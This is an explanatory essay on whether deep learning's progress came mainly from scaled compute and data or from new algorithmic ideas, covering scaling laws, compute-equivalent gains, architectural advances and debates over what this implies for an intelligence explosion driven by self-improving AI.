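# Did deep learning advance through scaled inputs or new ideas? The evidence and what it implies for self-improving AI

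## What the claim says and how progress is measured

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data. Almost every well-known AI system of the past decade uses it, including chatbots such as ChatGPT. As these systems quickly improved, developers spent far more on chips, text and staff for each one, and researchers changed how the networks were designed and trained. People argue about how much of the improvement came from the spending and how much from the ideas, mostly because of what the answer might imply for AI systems that do AI research themselves.

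The question matters because of an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself. Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes the same loop, in which a machine that raises its own intelligence also gets better at raising it. A narrower version is the software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate while the stock of chips stays fixed.

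### The claim and its parts

Some sceptics of an intelligence explosion argue that AI has improved the way ordinary tools do, through investment and tinkering. Their claim has three parts, and a person can accept one without accepting the next.

One part of the sceptics' claim is that the gains came from scaled inputs: more compute, data, parameters, staff and money, applied to broadly unchanged methods. The rival explanation is algorithmic advances, meaning changes to a network's architecture, its optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network during training) or another part of the training method. Better data could fit either explanation, since adding a billion words looks like scaling an input but filtering for the useful ones looks like a new idea. Researchers disagree about how to classify it.

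Sceptics also argue that, even if algorithmic advances mattered a great deal, researchers found them by trying many modifications and keeping the few that worked, with little insight into intelligence itself. This kind of search takes a lot of experiment compute, which is the compute used to test ideas rather than to do the final training run of a released model. Estimates of efficiency gains can't show how researchers found the advances, because a deep theory and a lucky guess could produce gains of the same size.

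Sceptics conclude from these two historical claims that self-improving AI will need the same inputs. In their view, a brilliant AI researcher without additional chips would lack what produced most of the earlier progress. This conclusion does not necessarily follow from the history. Human researchers may have relied on compute because it kept getting cheaper, and missed good ideas as a result. AI systems might also do the trial and error faster or with fewer trials. Equally, if ideas produced most of the past gains, it does not follow that self-improving AI will advance quickly, because the remaining ideas may be much harder to find.

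### What people design and what training produces

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called parameters, adds up the products and passes the sums through a fixed nonlinear function. A large language model has billions of parameters, which start out random. During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave the correct token a probability of about 15% every time would have a loss of 1.9. After each batch of text, the optimizer shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

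Pretraining is learning to predict large bodies of text in this way. Post-training is further training to follow instructions, reason or perform particular tasks.

People write the learning procedure, which includes the layers, the loss, the optimizer and the choice of data. Training, rather than a person, produces the steps by which the network answers a question about chemistry, for example. These steps take the form of parameter values, so researchers have to investigate the trained network to understand them. This makes the phrase "redesigned cognition" easy to misread. A larger model may well reason in ways that a smaller one cannot, but no person designed those ways of reasoning. The sceptics' claim is about human insight, and it leaves open whether trained systems think differently from their predecessors or from us.

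I. J. Good wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine would first require understanding more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He also guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and deep learning has developed in line with that guess. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether anything like the understanding he expected came with the circuitry.

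Two network designs recur in this dispute. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for text until 2017, reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. Learned gates control how much of the old memory stays and how much new information enters. Information from early in a passage must be preserved through every later update. Each step also depends on the one before it, so training is hard to spread across many processors. The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, has no running memory. Its central operation, attention, computes at each position a weighted mix of information directly from the other positions (in most language models, only the earlier ones), and training can process all the positions of a passage at once. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared the two designs at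 equal parameter counts. LSTMs did as well as Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones, as one would expect when the memory is rewritten at every step.

### Scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kaplan and colleagues give a rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and four to compute the update. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

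A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's error from its compute, parameters and data. The simplest version uses compute alone:

$$L = L_{\text{irr}} + A \, C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ is training compute, and researchers fit $A$ and $\alpha$ to the results of many training runs. The irreducible loss, $L_{\text{irr}}$, is the part that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) identifies it with the entropy of natural text. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that their models were approaching it and left it out of their fits, though they noted that the curve must eventually flatten.

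The excess loss (total loss minus irreducible loss) forms a straight line when plotted against compute with both axes logarithmic, and the steepness of that line is $\alpha$. The exponents are small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 for small Transformers of modern design. At that value, ten times more compute removes only about a fifth of the excess loss, and halving it takes roughly 1,700 times more compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the line as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes, so extending it far beyond the measured range is uncertain.

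A formula in compute alone doesn't show how to divide that compute between model size and data. The same amount can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on a lot of it. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most new compute into size. Given ten times the compute, they advised making the model about five times larger and using only about twice the data. Developers largely followed this advice, and for a couple of years many of the largest models trained on around 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

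Hoffmann and colleagues, at the laboratory DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and recommended instead that parameters and data increase in equal proportion. Ten times the compute budget then means about 3.2 times as much of each. They split the excess loss into two parts, one from having too few parameters and one from having too little data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that if both parts shrink at about the same rate, the best ratio of data to parameters hardly changes with budget and is about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's existing model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about one token for each. The team used the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, including by more than seven points on the exam-style benchmark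 MMLU.

The two laws disagreed partly because of the learning rate, a hyperparameter (a training setting that the researcher chooses) that controls the size of each update. It normally declines over a run on a fixed schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the earlier study used one schedule for every run and measured losses partway through. Those losses were higher than they would have been in runs scheduled to end at that point, so training on less data looked less effective than it is. The earlier study also relied on much smaller models. The case is instructive for the sceptics' claim because the correction came from better measurement, which took several hundred experiments but no new architecture or larger final training run. Gundlach and colleagues class the switch to the newer law as algorithmic progress and estimate that it was worth a factor of 3.7 in compute at the scale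 of 2023.

Developers don't always follow either law, because both minimise only the cost of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now often deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, since a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

It is hard to say whether a 0.05 drop in loss is large, or how it compares with a ten-point gain on a mathematics test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measure each improvement by how much extra training compute would produce the same effect. They call this the compute-equivalent gain.

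Suppose an old method needs 8 units of compute to reach a certain loss, and a new method needs 2. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 8 divided by 2, or 4. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. A developer who uses 2 units with the new method has 8 units of effective compute, because the old method would have needed 8 to reach the same loss.

Davidson and colleagues start from a fixed budget instead of a fixed loss. They estimate how large a budget a model without the improvement would need to match the improved model's performance at the original budget. The gain is the larger budget divided by the original. They applied this method to improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Because they took their numbers from published results, many of their gains are only lower bounds.

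The conversion lets us combine the effects of spending and methods over several years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares GPT-2 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2023. Training compute rose about 10,000-fold between them. If methods also became three times more efficient each year for four years, they contributed another factor of about 80, so effective compute rose roughly 800,000-fold. The factor of 10,000 is based on estimates of how much computation the two training runs used. Most of the argument is about numbers like the factor of 80, which depends on an assumed yearly rate.

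Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Most estimates put the fall at several-fold a year, with very wide error bars. Many papers call it algorithmic progress, but according to an essay in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, that name is a bit of a misnomer because better data may account for much of the fall.

A compute-equivalent gain is specific to the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues caution that an improvement equivalent to five times the compute on one benchmark may be equivalent to much less overall. Learning to use a calculator, for example, helps with sums, while more pretraining tends to help with nearly everything. A fair comparison also needs a well-tuned baseline, meaning an older method whose hyperparameters have been searched as carefully as the new one's. If researchers tune the new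 method but run the old one on inherited settings, some of the measured gain comes from tuning. Researchers can also run an ablation, in which they remove or revert one component of a modern system and measure how much worse the system performs.

### Parallel and steeper curves

The gain of 4 in the example applies to a single level of loss. The gain at lower losses depends on the slopes of the two lines. The table continues the example with two possible new methods, both of which need 2 units where the old method needs 8.

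| Target | Old method | New method, parallel line | New method, steeper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate loss | 8 units | 2 units (gain 4) | 2 units (gain 4) |
| Lower loss | 800 units | 200 units (gain 4) | 50 units (gain 16) |

An advance is scale-invariant if it doesn't change $\alpha$. It shifts the whole line sideways, so its gain is the same at every budget. An advance that raises $\alpha$ is scale-dependent, because it tilts the line and its gain grows with the budget. A researcher who tests only at the moderate loss can't tell the two new methods apart, and may need a lot of experiment compute to find out which one is worth having.

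The made-up numbers in the table's steeper column are close to a real case. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers, a ratio of about 1.4, which is nearly the ratio the table implies. Because the exponents differ, they define the gain as a function of compute, whereas earlier work mostly used a single number. Their largest models had under 30 million parameters, so we can only extrapolate how far this difference persists at the size of commercial systems.

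Slopes matter to the sceptics' claim because a measured gain can grow without new ideas. A developer could adopt a method with a steeper slope, discover nothing afterwards, and still see the method's gain over the old one grow as it bought more chips. Someone who tracked only the gain might mistake this growth for a steady supply of new ideas. In a software intelligence explosion the number of chips does not increase, so this growth would stop, and further gains would have to come from advances that nobody has found yet.

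## The case that more compute and data did the work

The sceptics' argument starts from the history of AI and ends in a forecast about AI systems that improve AI. Few of them write it out in full. Put together from what several of them have said, it goes like this:

1. The gains came mostly from scaled inputs.
2. Researchers found the algorithmic advances by costly trial and error.
3. An AI system that does research will therefore be a better tool inside the same process, and the supply of compute and data will still set the pace.
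4. So self-improvement will be gradual.

We can use the historical record to check the claims about what produced the gains and how researchers found the advances, but the claim about AI researchers is a forecast. Even if it is right, it implies gradual self-improvement only if we also assume that AI systems can't quickly bring in more chips and data themselves, which sceptics rarely state.

Gradual progress can still be fast. Developers have been raising training compute about fivefold a year, and a field whose inputs grow at that rate can change a lot in two years without any feedback loop. The sceptics deny only that AI's own contribution will make progress keep accelerating.

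### Sutton's bitter lesson

Many people who credit compute and data for deep learning's progress cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward). Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. He argues that this is because computation keeps getting cheaper, but too slowly for anyone to notice within a single research project. Building in human knowledge therefore looks like the best approach to a researcher with a few years and a fixed machine, but the resulting system can't use the far greater compute that becomes available later.

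He gives four cases. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search and special hardware, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with a value function, an estimate of who is winning that they learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, programs that used built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, statistical models of sequences that needed much more computation. Vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and other hand-designed features. Deep networks keep little of that beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and they perform much better.

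These cases support a narrower claim than the sceptics need. Sutton compares methods that can use more compute with methods that can't, and in each case the winners had a different idea, such as hidden Markov models or self-play, as well as more compute. He gives no measurements, so we can't use his essay to work out how much of any gain came from each. He also doesn't discuss an intelligence explosion, and someone who expects one could endorse his closing call for AI systems that can make discoveries as we do.

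In the 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people use his essay "The Bitter Lesson" to justify scaling up language models. Sutton replied that language models use enormous amounts of computation but also rely on huge amounts of human knowledge, and that the text on the internet is finite. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. He also called the lesson an empirical observation about one period of history, which need not hold for the next 70 years. But he thinks researchers will eventually reach superintelligence, so his views give little support to the sceptics' conclusion.

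In that conversation, Patel suggested that self-improving AI might make hand-crafted research worthwhile. He thought such research had lost because compute grew exponentially and human effort did not. AI systems doing research would run on chips, so their number would grow along with compute. Sutton was doubtful. He pointed to AlphaZero, the game-playing program that DeepMind built after its Go program AlphaGo, which improved on its predecessor by learning from experience without human knowledge. But that is one comparison in board games, where a program can play itself millions of times and the result of each game is clear.

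### AlexNet, GPT-3 and the shape of a network

The history of deep learning itself gives the sceptics better evidence. In 2012 a network now called AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built the network and trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards (GPUs). In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) they wrote that all their experiments suggested the results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

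This is a plain statement of the sceptics' view, but the same paper contains evidence for the other side. The team replaced the usual smooth nonlinear function with a simpler one, the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. In a test on a small network, this change let them reach a given training error six times faster. Changing one line of arithmetic therefore gave a compute-equivalent gain of about six on that test.

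OpenAI's step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is a cleaner case. Brown, Mann and colleagues, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), kept GPT-2's design, except that some attention layers covered only nearby positions, and raised the number of parameters from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. They also trained seven smaller models by the same recipe on the same amount of text, which comes close to a controlled experiment on size. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time. The full model got every two-digit addition and 98.9% of the subtractions right, though nobody had designed anything in it for arithmetic. The comparison doesn't show whether an older design would have improved as much at that size, because every model in it was a Transformer.

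Kaplan and colleagues, whose scaling laws appeared the same year, found that even the proportions of a Transformer matter little. A fixed number of parameters can go toward depth (more layers) or width (more numbers for each layer to process). Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely changed the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, the shape OpenAI had used for GPT-2.

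Even a small reduction in loss takes a lot more compute. On Kaplan and colleagues' own fit, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of $-0.05$, so lowering it by 3% takes about 1.8 times as much compute. A factor of 1.8 is still small beside a thousandfold increase in scale, so I think this result supports the sceptics on choices of depth and width. It doesn't extend to larger design changes, such as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

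### How fast the inputs grew

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval fourfold to sixfold), through more and better chips and longer training runs. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$, so the largest known run grew roughly 1,600-fold in five years. The pace was similar before language models became dominant. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts growth at 4.4-fold a year since 2010 and attributes most of it to higher spending.

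Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that rate and the growth rate of training compute describe the same runs, a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before, and the rest of the growth came from bigger budgets. This doesn't fit Sutton's explanation well, because he relied on computation getting cheaper. Budgets also can't grow this fast for long, since a run that cost $100 million would cost more than $50 billion after five years. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly than training compute, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports. Epoch nevertheless expects the growth in training compute to continue through 2030.

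If more compute and data caused most of the progress, progress should slow when their growth slows. So far there has been no long slowdown to test this. Compute and capability rose together, but researchers also published new methods throughout those years, so the correlation alone can't show how much of the progress came from compute.

### Who draws the conclusion about takeoff

In 2008, before deep learning dominated the field, the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that a single AI project might improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson disagreed, arguing that a capable mind depends mostly on a large stock of specific knowledge and skills, which he called content, and much less on a few insights into architecture. Because content comes from many places, he expected projects that share and trade it to outpace one that works alone. In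 *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), he imagined 20 deep insights that each double a system's effectiveness, and he thought even the resulting gain of about a millionfold would be nowhere near enough.

Language models partly support Hanson's view, since they need vast amounts of content. But in 2008 he also defended Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Sutton's lesson counts against him here, because a general learning method extracted the content from ordinary text. Hanson does expect very rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but he expects it to be spread across the economy instead of concentrated in one system.

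François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued against an intelligence explosion in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real and gave the example of science, which produces technology that speeds up further research. But he said that science consumes exponentially more resources while producing roughly linear progress. He cited work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of past discoveries and the ratings stayed flat over time. He attributed this to bottlenecks, because when people improve one part of a system, another part limits progress.

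Expert ratings are subjective, and at most they show that discoveries take more and more resources. That would be a problem for self-improving AI whether its past gains came from compute or from ideas, so Chollet's argument doesn't depend on the sceptics' account of deep learning's history. His analogy is weakest on labour. No one has ever been able to make copies of the best scientists, but people who expect an intelligence explosion think AI developers will be able to copy their best AI researchers.

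The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely even less on that history. They published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025 and later a guide to it in their newsletter of the same name. They think self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside its technical design. They expect AI to affect society slowly even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because people and institutions take time to adopt a technology. Narayanan, whom O'Reilly quoted, doesn't think recursive self-improvement would be an exception. He and Kapoor add that AI researchers are nowhere near achieving it and may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms, but their main argument doesn't depend on either claim.

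Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, an open recipe for post-training, comes closest to holding every premise. *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025) is his response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents speed up AI research 100-fold or more. He writes that progress is "too correlated with increased compute" to become a self-sustaining loop. He also discounts some of the apparent progress because, he says, developers treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay up to millions of dollars for data that looks almost identical to the test questions.

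Lambert describes research as messy, with people poking around in the data, building intuitions and sometimes launching a big training run on a hunch. While working on Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also improved mathematics and reasoning, which he calls a lucky find. Trials like these use a lot of compute, and Epoch AI reported in 2026 that final training runs account for only a minority of developers' spending on research compute. But Lambert also credits ideas, including the decision to train GPT-3 at all, and he doubts that AI systems will have ideas of that kind soon.

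By 2026, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepted that models were already helping to improve themselves. He expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential, and he illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI agents speed up a share $p$ of the work by a factor $s$, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If agents did 90% of the work instantly, the job would get done only ten times faster, because the other 10% would take as long as before. In Lambert's view, the remainder is the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

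A reader who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely had already challenged this picture in the comments on Interconnects. *AI 2027* forecasts only about a fivefold speed-up from automating engineering, and the reader thought threefold more realistic. Its larger figures apply once AI systems beat the best people at the whole job, including the messy data work and the search for new paradigms. The remaining work would then depend only on experiments, not on human intuition. Lambert doubts that AI systems will get that far in the next few years, but that forecast about capabilities doesn't follow from how much compute past progress used.

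| | Gains came mostly from inputs | Advances came from costly trial | AI researchers stay tools in a process that inputs limit | Self-improvement will be gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Partly: methods that use compute win | No stated view | No stated view | No stated view on speed; expects superintelligence |
| Hanson | Partly: content matters more than architecture | Partly: many small contributions | Doesn't rely on it | Only for a single project |
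| Chollet | Doesn't rely on it | Partly: discoveries get more expensive | Yes: new bottlenecks appear | Yes |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Don't rely on it | Don't rely on it | Yes, but the main limits are outside the technology | Yes, mainly for effects on society |
| Lambert | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for the next few years | Yes |

### What would have to be false

The claim about inputs faces strong evidence against it if newer methods do far better than older ones with the same training compute and data. Even a large gap would not quite settle the question, because some advances help more at larger scales, so growth in compute widens the gap. The claim about costly trial and error is false if researchers found the important advances through theory, or through experiments so small that compute hardly mattered.

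Refuting either claim would remove the sceptics' reason for expecting gradual self-improvement, but Chollet's objection about bottlenecks would still stand.

The forecast could also be wrong even if both historical claims are true. AIs doing research might choose their experiments so well that they need a tenth as many, or learn from small runs what people could learn only from large ones. They might also earn money to buy more chips, or design better ones. Limited inputs would then no longer keep progress gradual, but because the speedup would depend on added hardware, it would not be a software intelligence explosion.

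## The case that new ideas did the work

People who credit new ideas for deep learning's progress can accept every figure on the growth of compute. But they doubt that this compute would have achieved as much with 2012's methods, and they doubt that trial and error finds only modest improvements.

### Ideas that made more compute usable

A larger training run is worth paying for only if the network still learns at that size and the chips spend little time idle. For a long time, researchers could not rely on either.

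Large networks were hard to train largely because of their depth. To update a network, the training program works backwards from the loss through the layers, calculating how a change in each parameter would affect the loss. The calculation passes a signal from layer to layer, and each layer multiplies it by a factor that depends on that layer's parameters. If the factor is 0.8 at every layer, the signal is about 70,000 times weaker after 50 layers, and the early layers barely learn. If the factor is 1.2, the signal is about 9,000 times stronger, and the updates are far too large. A researcher with ten times more compute therefore could not simply use it to add more layers.

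Better initialization sets the scale of the random starting parameters so that signals neither grow nor shrink as they pass through the network. A unit that adds up 1,000 inputs produces larger sums than one that adds up ten, so its parameters have to start smaller. With ReLUs, which set about half of their inputs to zero, the right variance for the starting parameters is $2/n$ for a unit with $n$ inputs. Parameters twice the right size would double the signal at every layer, multiplying it by about $10^{15}$ over 50 layers.

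Initialization controls the scale of the signals only at the start of training. Once the optimizer changes one layer, the inputs to all later layers change, and their scale can drift. Normalization corrects this drift throughout training. For a group of numbers inside the network, it subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies by a learned factor. Because the signals stay in a stable range, researchers can use higher learning rates and finish training sooner.

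Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a 14-fold reduction in compute from batch normalization, which normalizes values using their mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples. The figure comes from the method's inventors, and Hernandez and Brown caution that authors have an incentive to emphasise novelty. But they also tried a few times to train a later network, ShuffleNet, without batch normalization, and it never learned. They suspected that careful initialization would have fixed this, so batch normalization may not have been the only solution.

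Even with both of these improvements, very deep networks did worse than shallower ones, including on their training images. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes $x + f(x)$ instead of $f(x)$. If a layer has nothing useful to contribute, training only has to push $f(x)$ towards zero, and $x$ passes through unchanged. The factor in the backward calculation becomes $1 + f'(x)$, so part of the signal reaches the early layers at full strength. Researchers could then train networks with more than a hundred layers.

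The Transformer reduced the time that chips sit idle. An LSTM processes a passage one token at a time, and each step is too small to occupy a GPU that can do thousands of operations at once. Developers could process more passages in parallel, but beyond a certain number the extra passages hardly improve each update. Attention processes the whole passage in a few large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very efficiently and which developers can split across many chips. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the Transformer also needed 61 times fewer operations than a translation model from three years earlier, but that count leaves out the benefit of keeping chips busy.

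Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so 8,000 tokens require 64 million scores, and a model repeats the calculation many times in every layer. The usual program wrote all the scores to the GPU's main memory, read them back to turn them into weights, then wrote the weights and read them back. GPUs do arithmetic much faster than they move numbers in and out of main memory, so moving the numbers took most of the time.

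FlashAttention, published in 2022, works through the scores in blocks that fit into a small, fast memory on the chip. The weights depend on a sum over all the scores for a token, so the program keeps a running total and rescales its earlier results with each new block. The answer is the same as the standard method's, except for rounding. But the program never stores the full table of scores, so its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the passage instead of the square of the length, which lets developers train on much longer passages.

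FlashAttention does slightly more arithmetic than the usual program because it recalculates some blocks instead of storing them. Measured in FLOP, it is therefore slightly less efficient. But each chip does more useful work per hour, so a developer can afford a larger training run, and historians of AI then count the difference as more compute. Hernandez and Brown likewise leave better use of GPUs out of their estimates. Some of what looks like scaled inputs is therefore the result of ideas.

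The ideas also depended on compute. A residual connection does little for a three-layer network, and FlashAttention matters most for long passages, which few people once had the compute to train on. If progress needed both compute and ideas, there is no unique way to divide the credit between them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks compute alone would have been enough. It is a weaker reply to those who compare AI with ordinary tools, because ordinary tools also depend on technical improvements, as jet engines needed better alloys before they could run hotter. All five ideas keep numbers in range or chips busy, and none required a theory of intelligence.

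### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three builders, called roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. In the first period, people tinkered and looked for interesting results. Then scaling laws and GPT-3 persuaded them that scaling up one recipe of compute, data and network size would keep improving results, and companies liked this low-risk way to invest. He thinks the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers", because the data for pretraining is finite and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

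Batch normalization, residual connections and the Transformer all date from his age of research, but FlashAttention and Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the scaling laws came out in 2022, after it ended. His dates seem to describe where most people put their effort better than when useful ideas appeared.

Sutskever also argued that good ideas don't need the largest computers. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs of the time, which he equated to about two current ones. Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard only after people had validated it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. He had just said that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the computers to demonstrate them convincingly. He also has a stake in the argument, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised less money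 than its largest rivals and is betting on new research.

### The gain that makes a task possible

Estimates of efficiency usually start from an existing result. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, but this doesn't include the improvements that made that accuracy possible. They think those improvements were probably a larger part of progress.

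They illustrate this with DQN, a DeepMind program from 2013 that learned to play video games. They suggest that if someone had simply scaled it up to play Go, it could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute, or even more, to play as well as AlphaGo. They also argue that, far enough back, the only known method for many tasks was to try every possibility. The compute this needs grows so steeply with the size of the problem that no achievable amount would be enough. Compared with that, the first system that works at all is an astronomical gain in efficiency. They infer that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability appears than afterwards.

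Nobody ran the Go comparison, so the factor of 1,000 is a guess. It also depends on the choice of older method, and a worse one can make the factor arbitrarily large. Hernandez and Brown accept that some of these comparisons would produce a huge number with little meaning, and recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead.

Even a hidden 1,000-fold gain in efficiency wouldn't show that new ideas contributed more than compute. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so it increases 1,000-fold in a little over four years. By Hernandez and Brown's figures, compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while measured efficiency in image recognition improved 25-fold. Multiplying that 25-fold gain by a hidden 1,000 gives 25,000, still less than the growth in compute. This comparison is crude because it mixes image recognition with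 Go, but it suggests that methods could have contributed nearly as much as compute, though not more.

The argument is much stronger if the old method levels off below the target, because then no amount of compute would have reached it without the new idea. To find out, researchers would have to train the old method at several sizes and extrapolate from the results.

### How little text a person needs

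People learn language from far less text than models do, which suggests that much better learning methods exist. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person who hears and sees 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions, which is at least 50,000 times as many and, at the upper end, the millionfold difference he emphasises. Counting images and sounds raises the human total to tens or hundreds of billions, but Patel argues that people who are blind or deaf go without much of this input and are just as intelligent.

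A larger model needs less data to reach the same loss, so perhaps models only have to grow to the size of a brain. Hoffmann and colleagues' split of the excess loss into a term for parameters ($N$) and a term for data ($D$) suggests otherwise:

$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

When a developer divides compute optimally, the parameter and data terms in the loss are roughly equal. An infinitely large model would eliminate the parameter term, so the data term could double without raising the loss. With the fitted $\beta$ of about 0.28, the model could then reach the same loss with about 12 times less data ($2^{1/0.28}$). Patel puts the saving at about tenfold. Both figures are far smaller than the gap of 50,000 times or more, and he concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The formula may not hold at such extremes, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor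 to change the conclusion.

The usual objection is that people don't start from scratch, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution produced a brain that learns well. Patel answers that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, so our genes can't contain the equivalent of a trained model. He thinks evolution more likely gave us good hyperparameters and loss functions. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain how quickly we learn ancient skills such as seeing and moving. But our ancestors had no use for mathematics or programming, so he takes our ability to learn those as a sign that people simply have a better learning method.

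These answers show that a better method exists, but they give little reason to think it is easy to find. AI researchers are looking for good hyperparameters and loss functions, which evolution found through an enormous amount of trial and error.

The gap also doesn't show that past research achieved much. Patel doubts that developers have made much progress on sample efficiency (how much a system learns from a given amount of data) over the last few years, and he attributes most of the improvement in AI to more and better data. Someone can therefore use the same numbers to agree with the sceptics about the past but disagree about the future, because self-improving AI would have plenty to find if many ideas remain undiscovered.

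How much room there is for software progress depends on whether the brain also uses little compute, because software progress is measured by savings in compute. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, mentions a crude estimate of $10^{16}$ operations a second for the brain. Over 18 years that adds up to about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, some 20 times GPT-3's training compute but only about a ninetieth of Grok 4's. On this estimate, the gap in compute is far smaller than the gap in data. Sutskever also raised the possibility that neurons do more computation than people think, which would narrow the compute gap further.

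### What blind search produced in human evolution

A search without insight can yield more than small improvements to existing tools, though sceptics who stress trial and error tend to assume otherwise. Human evolution is an example. Natural selection can't plan ahead, and it is slow. Yudkowsky calculates that a mutation that raises fitness by 3% takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000, and has only about a 6% chance of spreading at all. Yet a few million years of such mutations led from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to people who do science.

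Yudkowsky thinks better algorithms account for most of the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence, even though our brains are about four times the size. He argues that organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a larger *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to produce human intelligence, people would probably have evolved much sooner. The brain also uses about 20% of the body's energy, and more efficient algorithms could have let it shrink and do the same work on less. Brains grew instead, so he infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, much as residual connections later made extra layers worthwhile.

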